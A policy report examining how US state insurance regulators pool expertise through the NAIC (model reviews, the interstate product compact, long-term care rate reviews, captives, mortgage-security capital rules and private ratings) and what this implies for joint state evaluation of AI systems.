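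The database matters because regulators using SERFF, the shared filing platform, can see only their own state's filings, whereas the team can see those of every state that has signed. The team can therefore notice when an insurer uses a different version of a model in another state. It used to write reports comparing the versions, but now does so only if it has staff available within 30 days of the request. This cutback is unfortunate because a department with no actuary needs the comparison to know whether an earlier report still applies.

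Under the contract, state insurance departments, including poor ones, get the NAIC's help free until a dispute with an insurer reaches a hearing. A state that wants to use the report at the hearing has to tell the NAIC and reimburse its reasonable expenses for helping. The NAIC gives no warranty and keeps ownership of its working papers and methods.

### Who gets a review

The team cannot take every model, so the draft manual set limits:

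- The team reviews models from the 20 largest insurance groups and from outside vendors licensed or operating in at least ten states. It can make exceptions, such as for a smaller company's novel method.
- A state can have two initial reviews in a calendar month, and states that have made fewer requests in the past six months get priority.
- At least four places a month stay open for states that must respond to a filing within a short period, often 30 days.
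- Each initial review comes with two more places for checking the insurer's answers.

A state can therefore get at most 24 initial reviews a year, and each may take up three places in the queue. Concentrating on national companies makes sense for a shared service, because many states can reuse the report. This focus is less useful to a state with many regional insurers, unless those insurers buy their models from a national vendor.

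Insurers disliked the size rule for different reasons. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), a trade group, argued in its comment letter that large companies can often afford better modellers, so size is a poor guide to risk. It suggested looking at complaint rates or having each insurance group's lead regulator grade how well the insurer governs its models. NAMIC thought all insurers should face consistent regulation and that the monthly limits could delay filings. It also reported that its members had generally found the NAIC's reviews slower than the states' own.

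Outsiders have little way to find out how many filings the NAIC team has reviewed or how often insurers changed their models as a result. The draft manual does not give the number of reviews or staff. The NAIC does not release the list of states that have signed agreements to use the service, though a state may say that it has, and NAMIC's letter discusses an agreement with Maine. The number of agreements would be a poor measure of use anyway, because states often sign only as a precaution in case their own expert resigns. The NAIC's 2024 budget added one modelling analyst to help with "rising demand for rate reviews", which suggests that the team is small.

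### What the team leaves to the states

The team has no regulatory authority. It does not write objections for states to send or recommend that a state accept or reject a model or variable. It also does not separately analyze whether a variable is correlated with characteristics that insurers cannot legally use, or whether a model has a disparate impact, meaning that its results are worse for a protected group even if the model never uses the protected trait.

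These limits make the service easier for states to accept. Under the contract, the report does not replace the department's judgment, and a commissioner who signs does not give up any power.

The limits also reflect disagreement among the states. At the November meeting, Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania's department complained about insurers that put customers in an "unknown" category when a data vendor returned nothing, sometimes because a name was misspelled or the vendor's system was down. In one filing, the vendor had no score for 45% of the policies. Another insurer proposed a rate for "unknown" territory more than 1,000% above the rate for known territory, and removed it only after Pennsylvania objected three times.

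McKenney wanted common standards. Missouri's representative saw no need for further action and thought it highly unlikely that the task force could agree on one response. Three months earlier, Florida's representative had said that asking every consumer about the missing data was unworkable, according to the minutes in the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2025). A central team could tell all three states how an insurer treats missing data, but at least one of them would disagree with any recommendation on whether to allow the practice.

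Still, the limits leave the most work to the departments least able to do it. A participant in the November discussion said that some states were catching the problems with "unknown" categories while others lacked the manpower. The team's high- and medium-priority questions probably give a weak department much of what it needs for its objections, but its staff must still choose which ones to press. *Actuaries at Play*, a Rough Notes column, similarly complained that the white paper carefully avoided setting any regulatory principles.

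The industry's letters are consistent with either view of the limits. Allstate wanted insurers to know when the team was reviewing their models, to talk to it earlier and to receive its reports. APCIA thought the checklists were too detailed. NAMIC wanted stronger confidentiality and urged states to rebuild their own staff. None of the three opposed the service itself, perhaps because the team was restrained, or perhaps because its reviews rarely burdened insurers much.

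The letters attached to the minutes came from Allstate, the two trade groups and regulators in Florida, Minnesota and Washington, and none came from a consumer group. Consumer advocates spoke about "unknown" data at the August meeting, where Michael DeLong of the Consumer Federation of America said that customers cannot see which factors go into their risk scores and so cannot correct mistakes. The service does not help customers with this, because only regulators can read the team's reports.

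Leaving approval to the states seems right, since they are accountable for the decision and their laws differ. Leaving disparate impact out of the review is harder to justify. A central team could measure how a model's prices differ between groups and let each state decide what its law allows. The team would need data on race or a way to estimate it, and insurers would probably resist. But a state department with no actuaries is unlikely to do the analysis alone, and Colorado is unusual in developing its own tests.

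### Common training and standards

States can use each other's model reviews partly because actuaries share a profession. American actuaries pass exams set by a few societies and follow Actuarial Standards of Practice, one of which covers modelling. NAMIC asked the team to rely on these standards and to use the modelling standard's definition of a model. Regulators also check the exams. In 2025 a working group assessed the two main societies' teaching materials and decided which qualifications were enough for an actuary to sign an opinion on a property and casualty insurer's reserves.

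The laws are also similar. Nevada's representative told the task force that states have essentially the same general power to ensure that rates are not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, in wording that dates from 1971. So an actuary in Nevada can read a report from Kansas City and know what the author did and which legal standard the report might help apply.

As a joke about credentials, the fake filing names a certifier called Dug Waffles Kloese, apparently a dog, who claims three years' experience "working closely with a credentialed P&C Actuary". A trained reviewer would stop there and ask who had really built the model. People who evaluate frontier AI models have no system of exams and binding standards comparable to the one for actuaries. States sharing that work would therefore first have to agree on who is competent to do it and what a proper evaluation includes.

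Actuarial methods also fit some models better than others. APCIA noted that a modern tree-based model may combine hundreds or thousands of decision trees, so it has no simple table of current and proposed factors for a reviewer to compare. The factors in a neural network may mean even less to a regulator. APCIA's members would like less paperwork, but the technical point is sound. A team trained on GLMs would need different tests for these models.

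States also share the work of reviewing life insurers' reserves. Under principle-based reserving, life insurers use their own models to help calculate how much to set aside for future claims, where they once relied on fixed formulas. Before the change, the NAIC wanted more actuaries and its own modelling software to check that insurers used their models appropriately and to support states that asked, according to *Proposed NAIC Budget Seeks 3.48% Revenue Hike for 2016 Fiscal Year* (2015). A confidential group of state regulators, the Valuation Analysis Working Group, now reviews these reserves with help from NAIC actuaries. States have a stronger reason to cooperate on reserves than on prices, because they already depend on one another to keep insurers solvent.

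### Testing AI on the fake filing

Perez and Kloese built their filing partly to find out whether AI could do the team's job. They gave the filing to four AI models with instructions based on the NAIC's GLM checklist and counted how many of the 30 faults each found. Then they revised the instructions to cover what the models had missed and ran the test again.

| Model | Faults found, first round | Faults found, second round |
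|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 14 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 14 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-5, then GPT-5.2 | 2 | 14 |

The second round overstates the models' ability, because the new instructions were written by someone who knew the answers and the filing was the same. OpenAI's model also changed between rounds. In the first round, none of the four models identified that the certifier was unqualified or that the insurer claimed to use an identity link for factors that multiply. DeepSeek did worse with the more specific instructions and no longer mentioned the search for low p-values, which it had identified in the first round.

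Perez and Kloese concluded that AI probably should not review a GLM but could certainly assist. They argued that no list of questions would cover every possible fault and that experts still had to check the output for invented findings. Companies have since replaced all four models with stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI could do with the filing now. Perez and Kloese proposed retesting as new versions appeared, and either building an agent or training a private model on the team's past reports. NAMIC (2026) reported in August that the task force's training sessions had covered the work.

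For now the team uses Microsoft's Copilot for tasks such as writing code and extracting basic information when scheduling a review. The NAIC's security rules prohibit using Copilot on any document labelled more sensitive than public, which presumably limits its use on real filings. A confidential in-house model would avoid this restriction, and could eventually let the team drop some of its monthly limits.

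### The June 2026 breach

A shared review service depends on companies and states trusting it with their confidential information. In July 2025, eleven months before the PeopleSoft breach, NAMIC asked how the NAIC would protect material in the model database and whether it would audit access.

ShinyHunters had been using the flaw since 27 May, and Oracle released an emergency fix on 10 June, according to SC Media's *NAIC confirms cyberattack after ShinyHunters claims 3.1TB data theft* (2026). The NAIC discovered the intrusion on 11 June and announced it on 17 June. The hackers first claimed to have 2.1 million insurer filing documents. They later cut the number to 260,000 and blamed the error on "an AI-generated misinterpretation of the underlying data", SecurityWeek reported.

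In its own account, *An Important Update on the NAIC's Security Incident*, the NAIC (2026) confirmed the theft of three kinds of data:

- insurers' financial statements, which were already public
- credit ratings of insurers' investments, including confidential private ratings but not the reports explaining them
- technical material such as outdated logs and configuration files

The NAIC found that the hackers had not reached SERFF or TeamMate, the software that examiners use for their working papers. The model review database is not on its lists of unaffected systems, but the NAIC found no evidence that the hackers had reached any confidential information about insurers, which would include the team's reports.

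The separation between systems was only partly effective, because the hackers found information in PeopleSoft that let them into other storage areas, though not into the main regulatory systems. Hilton (2026) reported in *NAIC criticized over network flaws and communication after cyberattack* that NAMIC wrote a letter accusing the NAIC of failing to separate sensitive systems properly and of giving insurers no direct warning for almost a week.

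The disruption lasted longer than the intrusion. Some rating agencies stopped sending their data, so from 18 June the NAIC could not assign many of the risk grades that insurers use to calculate their capital. Insurers had to use grades based on 17 June ratings for their second-quarter reports. All the data feeds had resumed by 10 August, and the NAIC began publishing the grades again a week later.

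An AI evaluation unit that relied on voluntary access could lose it in the same way after a breach, even if the breach didn't affect its evaluations. A legal duty to provide the material would make it harder for developers to withdraw, but would also make the states more responsible for keeping the material safe. The states could reduce the risk by having reviewers test the most sensitive models on the developer's premises and pool only the findings. Those findings would still need protection, since a report on how to defeat a model's safeguards could be as useful to an attacker as the documents it was based on.

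## The insurance product compact and joint reviews of long-term care rates

The NAIC's pricing-model team leaves every decision to the state that asked for help. For life insurance, annuities and a few similar products, most states have gone further and given a joint commission the power to approve policies. For long-term care insurance, one of those products, they have also tried an advisory review, in which a team of state actuaries recommends how much an insurer may raise its prices and each state decides whether to follow the recommendation.

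### One approval for 48 jurisdictions

The states created the commission in response to another threat from Congress. In the late 1990s life insurers faced growing competition from banks and securities firms, which could launch a product nationally, while insurers needed approval state by state. Congress considered a second, federal charter for life insurers, according to the Insurance Compact's *Position Statement 1-2022* (2022). The states responded with the Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact, a contract among states that each legislature enacts as law. It covers life insurance, annuities, disability income insurance and long-term care insurance. Uniform rules seemed workable because people hold these policies for decades and keep them when they move, and the risks of death and illness do not depend on which state a person lives in.

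When a state passes the compact's statute, its insurance commissioner gets a seat on the commission. The commission adopts uniform standards for what a policy may contain, and by the end of 2025 it had 116. An insurer files a policy once with the commission's office and, if the policy is approved, can sell it in every member state that has not opted out of the standard. The standards apply only to products filed this way, and a company can still file state by state under each state's own rules.

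A state can reject one standard and remain a member of the compact. Its legislature can opt out, and so can its commissioner after finding that local needs outweigh the benefits of a national standard. Under the compact's text, reproduced in the South Carolina Code of Laws (2017), the commissioner must start by presuming that the standard protects consumers reasonably well. A state can also exclude all the long-term care standards when it joins. In 2025, North Dakota opted out for group disability income and Oregon for a type of annuity, while Arizona passed a law to opt in for long-term care.

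The compact's members are now 46 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. California, Florida, New York and South Carolina are not members. California and New York employed about a third of the insurance departments' life and health actuaries at the end of 2020, so they need a shared reviewer less than most states do. However, Texas also has many actuaries, and it did join.

### A small office with a large output

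The commission's office has 19 people, according to the Insurance Compact's 2025 annual report. Three are actuaries; in 2020, 29 states each had fewer than three on their own staff. Between June 2007 and the end of 2025, the office approved about 15,770 products, which would otherwise have required some 560,000 separate state filings, or about 35 per product. The 291 companies that registered in 2025 account for 85% of national premiums in these lines.

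A department with no actuary of its own gets a qualified review of the policy through the compact, and the approval takes legal effect in the state without any further work there.

Companies pay for the service. In 2025 they paid $1.5 million to register and $2.4 million in filing fees, against expenses of $3.6 million. They also still owe each state its usual filing fee. The office collected $3.1 million of these state fees and passed them on, so a legislature gives up no revenue by joining. The commission took a long time to support itself. It borrowed from the NAIC from 2007 to 2012 and did not earn enough to trigger repayment until 2019. At the end of 2025 it still owed about $1.1 million in principal. Once it repays that, the NAIC will in effect write off $713,000 in interest.

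The office's speed depends on very few people, so one vacancy can delay products in 48 jurisdictions. Its expedited service, which began in 2019, has produced 1,223 approvals, according to the Insurance Compact's *Seven Years of Expedited Review*. But the office closed that queue for parts of 2025, when it had a vacancy for an actuary, was moving to the new version of SERFF, and was receiving complicated annuity filings with an average of 12 forms each. *Insurance Compact warns NAIC some annuity designs 'quite complicated'* (Hilton, 2025) quotes Katie Campbell, one of the office's actuaries, as saying of another group of annuities that "it takes quite a bit of time to understand what they're doing".

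### *Amica v. Wertz*

A dispute over one life insurance claim exposed the compact's legal weakness. In January 2014 Amica Life sold a Colorado customer a $500,000 policy that named Michael Wertz as beneficiary. The policy followed the commission's standard and excluded death by suicide in the first two years. A Colorado statute allows insurers to exclude it only in the first year. The customer died by suicide in March 2015, in the policy's second year, and Amica refused to pay.

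A federal trial court sided with Amica. The federal appeals court then asked the Colorado Supreme Court whether the state's legislature could give an interstate commission the power to approve policies under a standard that differed from state statute. In *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020), the Colorado court answered that the legislature could not.

The court relied on the non-delegation doctrine, which prevents a legislature from giving away its power to make law. A legislature may set a framework and let an agency fill in the details, but it may not let the agency contradict a statute. The two-year exclusion contradicted the statute's one-year limit. Colorado's commissioner sat on the commission and may have voted for the standard, but this did not change the result because only the legislature can override its own statute.

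Amica's best argument was that the legislature kept control through its right to opt out. The court doubted that this right was effective, since a standard could be proposed and take effect while the legislature was not in session. Even if the legislature opted out, the improper standard would have applied until then. The court also found no authority for excusing an improper delegation just because the legislature could later undo the result.

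Amica also argued that interstate bodies differ from ordinary state agencies. Compact rules sometimes override state law, but Congress had approved the compact in every case Amica cited. Congressional approval turns a compact into federal law, which prevails over state law. The court held that Congress had not approved the insurance product compact.

The ruling left the compact in place and concerned only standards that conflict with Colorado statutes. Still, *Interstate Insurance Compact Dealt Blow in Colorado Decision* (2020), a commentary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, called it a "stunning setback for state insurance regulation". Other states have similar doctrines, and their courts could follow Colorado's or disagree with it. The commission's position statement cites an article noting that a federal appeals court and the District of Columbia's highest court had let compacts without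 congressional consent override conflicting local law.

### How the commission responded

The commission responds that Congress did consent, with little notice, in 2006. That year a federal law authorised the District of Columbia to join an insurance product compact and to delegate the necessary powers to a joint commission. The commission argues that Congress thereby approved the compact's aims, and such approval would give the uniform standards the force of federal law. It relies on *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), in which the US Supreme Court inferred consent to a state boundary from Congress's later use of it.

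The argument is plausible but uncertain. The 2006 provision concerns what the District may do, and a court might hesitate to read it as settling the law in 46 states. The compact's founders had not asked Congress for consent because they thought the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which left insurance to the states, made it unnecessary. The commission learned of the 2006 argument from a governance review after the Colorado ruling, according to the Insurance Compact's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Congressional Consent Position Statement*. Amica and Wertz then settled, so the appeals court never considered the argument.

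The commission amended its standard to allow a shorter suicide exclusion where state law requires one (Insurance Compact, 2023). The change restored Colorado's one-year limit but made the standard slightly less uniform across states.

South Carolina left the compact after a dispute with the commission. In December 2021 the commission voted to keep a rule that let it approve long-term care price increases below 15%, but a new South Carolina law required the state's insurance director to rule on every such increase, according to ThinkAdvisor's *South Carolina Withdraws From Interstate Insurance Compact* (2022). The commission suspended the rule for South Carolina in spring 2022, but the state still repealed its compact statute that May. South Carolina had helped found the compact and was the first state to leave it, Hilton (2022) reported in *ACLI ‘disappointed’ by South Carolina decision to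 leave compact*. Policies that the commission had already approved stayed on sale in the state.

### Why states disagreed about long-term care prices

Long-term care insurance pays for nursing homes, assisted living or help at home. People typically bought it between 55 and 60 and claim after 80, so insurers went 20 years or more without much useful data on claims. They also expected far more customers to drop their policies or die early than did. Fred Andersen, Minnesota's chief life actuary, told Bohn (2026) in *Rate Increases for Long-Term Care Insurance* that in many cases three times as many people as expected still have their policies at the ages when claims are most common. Insurers asked the states for large price increases, and some customers' premiums have more than doubled.

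State statutes commonly require rates to be fair, reasonable and not misleading, but give little guidance on how to apply those terms. Some regulators capped increases, phased them in or limited them for the oldest customers, while others approved more of what insurers requested. Two people with the same policy in different states could therefore pay very different prices.

Much of the disagreement is about who should pay for the original mistake. The usual measure is the lifetime loss ratio, the present value of all claims divided by the present value of all premiums. Insurers often aimed for 60% when they set the first price. Suppose 100 people have paid $150 a month for 20 years, and 40 of them will keep paying for another ten. The insurer now realises that it should have charged $200 from the start. It has collected $1.2 million too little, before interest.

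| Approach | New monthly premium | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| "If-knew": charge what the price should have been | $200 | 33% |
| "Makeup": restore the original loss ratio | $450 | 200% |
| Blend, with 40% of the weight on makeup | $300 | 100% |

The makeup premium is so high because the 40 people who remain must each pay an extra $250 a month to cover the shortfall for all 100, and it rises further as more people leave. Minnesota's method blends the two approaches and gives makeup less weight as the original group shrinks. Its weight here is 40% because 40% of customers remain. The insurer must then absorb part of the result, and its share grows as its past rate increases add up.

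### A joint recommendation

In 2019 the NAIC set up a task force of commissioners to make the states' rate decisions more consistent. After a pilot, NAIC members adopted a framework for joint reviews in April 2022. The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, said the pilot had never quite taken off (Morelli 2022, *NAIC OKs LTC Insurance Rate Review Structure*).

The December 2025 version of the NAIC framework calls for a team of five to seven actuaries from state departments. Each needs more than five years' experience with long-term care insurance and should expect to work about 20 hours a month during reviews. Insurers submit proposals voluntarily, and a proposal should normally seek a rate increase in at least 20 states and affect at least 5,000 customers. The team checks the insurer's assumptions and calculates an increase. If the insurer's original assumptions were out of line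 with the industry's, the team replaces the original premium with a higher benchmark, to keep companies from underpricing a product to win customers and then asking for a quick increase.

The team sends a draft report to the participating states and presents it on a call within a week. States have until day 21 to comment, and the final report follows on day 35. The insurer then files in each state as usual, and each state decides for itself. To get a review, an insurer must certify that it will not use the report to challenge a state's decision, unless that state relied on the report or agrees in writing. An insurer that breaks this promise loses access to future reviews.

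This thoroughly protects the states' authority, but it also lets a state ignore the report with little consequence. States are probably most tempted to do so where past regulators resisted increases, because the team recommends the largest percentage increases in the states that have approved the least. It does this to reach the same price for the same coverage everywhere.

### The 2025 revision and how often states follow

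At first the team applied two methods, Minnesota's and one from Texas. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators agree on single LTC rate review, punt cost-sharing details* reports that Andersen told regulators they had known "for over a year" that the methods weren't working. In December 2025 the NAIC's members adopted a single method based on Minnesota's, with Washington abstaining. For high cumulative rate increases, they also raised the insurer's share of the burden from 50% to 85%.

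The higher share is meant to help people aged 85 and over, many of whom have held their policies for 25 years or more. Some regulators feared that an explicit age rule would cause legal problems. Their analysis showed that the customers with the largest past increases tended to be the oldest, so they based the relief on past increases instead. Insurers generally wanted a strictly actuarial method, but most regulators thought insurers should bear more of the cost because they had known more than their customers about the risk of large increases. If an insurer needs the money to stay solvent, the team can waive some or all of the extra cost.

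Andersen told Bohn that states tended to follow the team's earlier recommendations when cumulative increases were small or moderate, and to diverge from them when the increases were very high. He gave no percentages. Because he helped lead the team, his account is informed but not independent. The NAIC plans to survey states on how they use the reports, but it will keep each state's answers confidential.

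If his account is right, states have followed the advice mostly when the decision was easy. The new formula should produce smaller recommended increases in the hard cases, which may lead more states to follow the advice. States' decisions would then be more consistent, but partly because the team had moved towards what reluctant states were already willing to approve.

The reviews also depend on a small number of specialists, several of whom have left in recent years. The framework therefore includes a programme that lets less experienced state actuaries work under a member of the team. The programme had held only a couple of meetings by mid-2026, but it is one of the few arrangements here that could build a weak department's own expertise.

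### Binding and advisory reviews of AI

The compact is the better model for a state with no AI specialists, because it makes a decision as well as giving an opinion. But it pooled a decision that the states were already making, since each had to approve the same kinds of insurance policy. Before AI regulators could do the same, their laws would have to require a decision in common.

AI regulators would also be in a weaker legal position than the insurance compact's founders, who could at least argue that Congress had left their subject to the states. If other courts followed Colorado's, a joint AI standard without congressional consent could not displace a stricter state statute. This is a useful protection for residents of strict states. For some years the compact gave Colorado's policyholders less than their own legislature had promised, until the commission let the stricter law prevail.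 An insurer can print a different exclusion for Colorado fairly cheaply, but a developer might find it much harder to train or test a separate model for one state.

The long-term care project was slow, even though an advisory review needs no legislation. Its framework took three years to adopt and more than three further years to revise. Colorado joined the compact in 2004, and the commission took its first filings in 2007. By January 2025, regulators had studied the long-term care problem for nine years, according to *‘We could analyze this forever’* (Hilton, 2025). They spent much of that time on how to divide the losses between companies and customers, a question that actuarial skill alone could not answer. The pricing-model team started work within about a year of the first request, probably in part because it does not recommend an outcome.

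A joint AI team could therefore begin fairly soon if it reported only what a system does and how it fails. Advice on whether the risk is acceptable would take longer to agree on, and states would probably ignore it most often in the cases that mattered most. Publishing which states followed the advice would put some pressure on them, though it might also lead a few not to take part.

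## Shadow insurance, mortgage securities and private credit ratings

States could ignore the joint reviews of long-term care prices, but they have much less room to ignore the rules on life insurers' capital. The NAIC also has unusually deep expertise in this field. Its committees write the reserve rules, accreditation pushes every state to adopt the main laws, and analysts in its Securities Valuation Office grade insurers' investments. Even so, over the past 25 years insurers have repeatedly found ways to hold less capital than the rules seemed to require, sometimes with regulators' agreement.

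### How life insurers moved their liabilities

In 2000 and 2003 the NAIC adopted rules that raised the reserves life insurers had to hold against some common policies, including term life insurance, far above what ordinary corporate accounting required. A 2002 South Carolina law let life insurers take advantage of the difference by setting up captives, here meaning reinsurers in the same corporate group as the insurer selling the policies. The insurer transfers some of its liabilities to the captive, which follows looser rules.

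Suppose an insurer has $130 million in assets and expects to pay $100 million in claims. The rules require it to hold 20% more than that, or $120 million, so it has $10 million to spare. It then sends half the policies to a captive, along with $50 million in assets. The insurer now has $80 million and must hold $60 million, so its spare capital has doubled to $20 million. The group as a whole has the same assets and owes the same claims as before.

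In *Shadow Insurance*, Koijen and Yogo (2016) measured this practice using the annual filings in which life insurers list their reinsurance agreements. They counted a reinsurer as "shadow" if it belonged to the insurer's own group, was not subject to the reporting and capital rules of the insurer's home state, and had no rating from A.M. Best, an agency that rates insurers. Liabilities sent to such reinsurers grew from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012. By 2012, the insurers that used them were passing on 25 cents of every dollar insured, up from 2 cents in 2002. Only 78 of the 521 insurers used shadow reinsurers, but those 78 had almost half the market.

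At MetLife, the largest US insurance group, the main New York company had passed on a net $39.1 billion in liabilities by 2012, nearly three times its own capital. A captive in Barbados had taken on $28.4 billion from the group's companies. Only $5.7 billion had gone to reinsurers outside the group, so nearly all the risk stayed with MetLife.

According to Koijen and Yogo, states compete for captives because they bring jobs and tax revenue, and 26 states had passed some version of a captive law by 2013. Vermont required a captive to have only $250,000 in equity and let it count bank letters of credit as assets. If a captive fails, its liabilities return to the insurer. If the insurer also fails, guaranty associations in the states where customers bought the policies cover its claims. Vermont could therefore collect the benefits while other states carried most of the risk. Regulators in those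 states could not see the captive's accounts, which were confidential outside its home state.

Customers did gain from shadow insurance. Koijen and Yogo estimated that the average company using it would otherwise have charged about 10% more for life insurance, and that the market would have been 7% smaller. If the NAIC's reserve requirements were excessive, captives partly corrected for that. But assuming that captives had no equity under the insurers' own accounting rules, and that their business was as risky as what the insurers kept, the average user's chance of default over ten years was 3.5 times as high as its reported capital implied. On the same assumptions, the expected loss was $14.4 billion, about a quarter of what the guaranty associations could pay.

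These estimates depend on their assumptions, because almost all the accounts were secret. The best evidence for them came from Iowa, which published the accounts of eight captives. Under the rules for ordinary insurers, six would have had significantly negative equity, and the eight together would have been $2.7 billion short in 2014.

### New York's call for a moratorium

New York's Department of Financial Services spent nearly a year investigating 80 insurers based in the state. In June 2013 it reported that 17 of them had shifted $48 billion in liabilities to affiliates elsewhere, according to AP's *New York faults 17 life insurers for shifting risk* (2013). Using information unavailable to outsiders, the department found that some captives relied on little more than a promise from their parent company. It had stopped approving similar deals in October 2011. It cited no case of an unpaid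 claim and declined to name the 17 companies.

New York could act only on its own insurers, so it asked other states to consider an immediate national moratorium. InsureReinsure reported that their regulators "responded coolly". The captive industry also objected. Dennis Harwick, president of the Captive Insurance Companies Association, complained in ProgramBusiness' *Groups Criticize NY Call for National Moratorium on Captive Approval* (2013) that New York was tarring all captives with a "broad brush". He had a point, since many captives just insure their owners' business risks. New York had a large staff and access to the evidence, but it could not get other states to agree to a moratorium.

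The NAIC eventually compromised. From 2015, a guideline required insurers using captives for the affected life policies to back a core part of the reserves with cash or other sound investments. The NAIC later turned the guideline into a model regulation and used accreditation to get states to adopt it. Principle-based reserving, which replaced fixed formulas for new policies, also gave insurers less reason to use captives.

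These rules only partly closed the original gap. They largely exempted existing deals and did not cover annuities, even though Koijen and Yogo had found that reinsurance of annuities within insurance groups more than doubled between 2007 and 2012. Insurers could also avoid the rules by using offshore reinsurers. In June, Berry (2026) reported in *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?* that life insurers had moved long-term liabilities into captives and offshore reinsurance, raising doubts about whether they had set aside enough for claims. The NAIC now lists closer scrutiny of offshore deals among its priorities.

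### Mortgage securities after 2009

Regulators themselves made the next change. Insurers must hold capital in proportion to the risk of their investments, and the NAIC measured that risk for most bonds by their credit ratings. In 2009, rating agencies were downgrading mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors from the repayments on a pool of home or commercial mortgages. Life insurers held $145 billion in home-mortgage securities without a government-linked guarantee. The industry was pressing for relief and said its capital requirements had risen fivefold in six months, to $11 billion, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Life Insurance Firms Seek Relief as Slumping Non-Agency MBS Push Capital Requirements* (2009).

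The NAIC stopped using ratings for these securities. It hired the investment manager PIMCO to estimate losses on home-mortgage securities, and a year later hired BlackRock to do the same for commercial ones. Under the new formula, each security received the standard NAIC capital charge closest to its expected loss as a percentage of its value on the insurer's books. For life insurers, the charges ran from 0.4% for the safest bonds to 30% for those in or near default.

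Suppose a bond has a face value of $100 and the model predicts that investors will lose $30 of it. The bond is rated CCC, well below investment grade, and under the old system that rating meant a charge of 23%.

| Value on the insurer's books | Expected further loss | Capital under the old system | Capital under the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 12.5% | $18.40 | $8.00 |
| $72 | 2.8% | $16.56 | $0.94 |
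| $68 | None | $15.64 | $0.27 |

This makes some sense, because an insurer that has already written the bond down to $68 has taken its loss, and the rating doesn't reflect the write-down. But $70 is only an average. If the housing market worsens and the bond pays $55, the insurer in the last row loses $13 and has 27 cents of capital to absorb it. Capital is meant to cover bad outcomes like this, and even a perfect estimate of expected losses would have left the insurer unprotected against one.

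Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, calculated that by 2012 the reform had cut the capital required for mortgage securities to $3.73 billion, from the $19.36 billion that the old system would have required.

Insurers also changed what they held. *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2022) compares mortgage securities with other bonds, whose rules did not change. After the reform, insurers were much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets, especially if they were short of capital. By 2015 mortgage securities made up 40% of the high-yield assets in insurers' bond portfolios, according to the 2020 draft by Becker and colleagues. Most of this came from insurers keeping old, poorly rated securities.

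Other things changed after 2009, so the comparison with other bonds alone does not prove that the formula was responsible. But the formula had sharp cut-offs, where a tiny difference in expected loss produced a large difference in required capital. Becker and colleagues compared securities just on either side of a cut-off, which allowed them to attribute the behaviour to the capital requirement.

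Hanley and Nikolova (2020), in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, also found benefits: insurers had less need to sell distressed mortgage securities, or to sell profitable corporate bonds to raise capital. Avoiding forced sales in a crisis is a reasonable aim for a regulator. But the new system also let insurers buy more low-rated mortgage securities while holding less capital against them, and those that stood to save the most capital were more likely to do so. Temporary relief would have dealt with the forced sales, but the formula was permanent and kept rewarding risk after the crisis.

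The Center for Economic Justice and the Consumer Federation of America criticised the plan to drop ratings at the time, according to GlobalCapital's *Consumer Groups Criticize Insurers’ MBS Capital Proposal*. The NAIC had bought better information about the securities than most states could have produced, then used it in a formula that gave the industry most of what it wanted. It is hard to say how much of this result came from lobbying and how much from regulators' fear that forced sales would damage insurers' solvency, because in 2009 either would have led to the same decision.

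### Private ratings that flatter

For most other bonds, insurers still rely on ratings. Since 2004 the NAIC has exempted a bond from review by its securities office if a recognised agency has rated it. The office converts the agency's rating into an NAIC grade, which determines how much capital the insurer must hold. State regulators therefore use the agencies' analysis at no cost to themselves. But an agency needs only federal recognition to qualify, and the NAIC's own staff admit that "regulators are relying on them with no oversight" (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne 2026, *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*).

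This arrangement matters more as insurers put money into private credit, meaning loans and similar debt not traded on public markets. Much of it carries a private letter rating, which the rating agency shows to investors and regulators but does not publish. Securities with such ratings made up 8,229 of the 19,443 securities filings that the NAIC reviewed in 2024, or 42%, up from 25% a year earlier, according to SFA's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use.

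The NAIC could check private ratings against its own analysts' grades. In 2023, 109 securities moved from a grade set by those analysts to one based on a private rating. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reported that about 97% of them got a better grade, by an average of 2.74 notches. A notch is one step on the rating scale, and three notches raise a bond from BB, which is junk, to BBB, which is investment grade. The average gap was 3.01 notches for small rating agencies and 1.9 for large ones.

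The comparison probably overstates the gap across all private ratings, because insurers had most reason to seek one where they expected it to beat the NAIC's grade. The NAIC's analysts might also be too harsh. Still, errors on both sides would have produced some private ratings below the NAIC's grades, and there were hardly any.

In May 2025 the NAIC took a report containing this analysis off its website. Its notice said that the report needed "further editorial work to clarify the analysis presented" and that readers could misconstrue or misuse the information. By then the rating agencies were arguing over the findings, which Fitch, a large agency, had used in its own report. Fitch replied to criticism by saying that NAIC studies from 2022 had reached similar conclusions and that it would update its report if the NAIC provided new information, according to FI Desk's *Rules & Ratings*. Nothing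 public shows that the industry asked for the withdrawal. The analysis was useful to anyone trying to judge the ratings, and a correction or a note on the small sample would have served readers better than removing it.

### Whether the NAIC can override a rating

In 2024 the NAIC gave its securities office a way to challenge ratings that it thinks understate the risk. The power took formal effect in January 2026, and a working group heard in August that it was operational. Lucas (2026), in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*, describes it as a power to "challenge and override" ratings. Sonnichsen and colleagues insist that the NAIC "cannot unilaterally reject or override a rating". The procedure is closer to their description:

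1. A regulator or an analyst in the securities office flags a rating that looks unreasonable. If an internal committee agrees, the office marks the security as under review.
2. Insurers that hold it have 45 days to send information, and can get 45 more.
3. The office does its own analysis and discusses it with the insurers. It can go further only if its grade differs from the agency's by at least three notches.
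4. A group of state regulators hears both sides, deliberates in private and votes. The insurer can bring the rating agency along.
5. If the vote goes against the rating, the insurer can use one from another approved agency if it has one. Otherwise the NAIC's own grade applies.

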